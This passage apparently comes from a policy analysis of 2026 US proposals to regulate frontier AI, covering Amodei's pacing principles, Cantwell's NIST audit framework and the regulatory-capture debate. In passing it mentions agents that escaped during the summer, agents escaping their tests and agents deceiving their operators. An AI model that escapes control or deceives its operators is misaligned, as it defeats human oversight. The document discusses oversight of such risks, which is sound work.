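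Dario Amodei's outline goes much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause but wants the law to limit how fast companies advance. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could use a defined administrative process, meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, to block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Covering internal work would close the gap in California's law that the summer's escaped agents exposed.

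Amodei does not define an unacceptable risk, so the strength of the power to block would depend on the officials using it. If their office lost its specialists, they might never use the power, or might use it as clumsily as in June. Licensed outside testers would make the system less dependent on government staff, but someone would still have to license and check them.

One part of the outline could work with a very small office. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to build later ones. A company can keep track of the waiting period without an agency's help. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before the model may do research that would improve future ones. But an official would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable, and check that nobody used them to build later models before the waiting period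 ended.

Embedded evaluators could do that checking, since Amodei would give them roughly the access that employees have. But they could come to see things as their hosts do. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations at power plants after at most seven years. AI evaluators would probably need to rotate much faster, because there are few companies and each could offer an evaluator a very well-paid job.

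The third proposal comes from Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat. Cantwell wants NIST to write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and agents that escape their tests. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary standards earlier in the year, so the proposal was a large move towards binding rules.

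In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said government experts could test for biological and nuclear weapons risks, while outside testers might be better at judging whether agents deceive their operators. The aide said enforcement was still undecided but could include civil or criminal penalties.

If NIST never finished the standards, the effect of Cantwell's framework would depend on a provision nobody has drafted yet. A law that barred release until an auditor had confirmed compliance could block every new frontier model, while one that required audits only once standards existed would leave developers free of that requirement in the meantime. Advocates who want the framework to survive a hostile administration should care about this provision at least as much as about the penalties.

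Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Cantwell could chair the committee again. But Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Republicans who might help override a veto may ask for preemption of state laws in return. Ted Cruz, the current chair, told reporters that a federal standard would have to deal with the "patchwork" of these laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal standard must replace them. Advocates would then face the same trade many of them refused in the Great American AI Act.

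### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the agency meant to regulate them, or use its rules to keep out rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

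Left-wing critics of the companies share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, favours regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A speed limit on the whole industry could preserve the companies' current ranking, which would benefit whichever is ahead.

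Amodei replies that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. This is a good reason for binding rules, but it doesn't settle who should write them. Sacks's own position has a similar weakness, because in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he leaves safety to the developers, which would give them more control over their own rules than a captured agency would.

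The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing that officials understand AI no better than its developers do, whereas aviation and drug regulators can draw on decades of experience. Amodei admits that developers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. This is a good reason not to give a new agency wide discretion right away. But Congress began regulating aircraft and pilots in 1926, and regulators gained much of their experience on the job.

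Drafters can make capture less likely. Fees should follow a fixed formula, so that companies can't bargain over them. The FDA, which has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years, and companies can use those talks to press for faster reviews. Assessors should take no money from the developers they judge, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes for the federal hacking tests. If state attorneys general share in enforcement, a company that won over the federal agency could still face enforcement by the states.

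Underfunding also makes regulatory capture more likely. An agency that cannot run its own tests has to rely on the companies' results, and often on the companies' former employees to interpret them.
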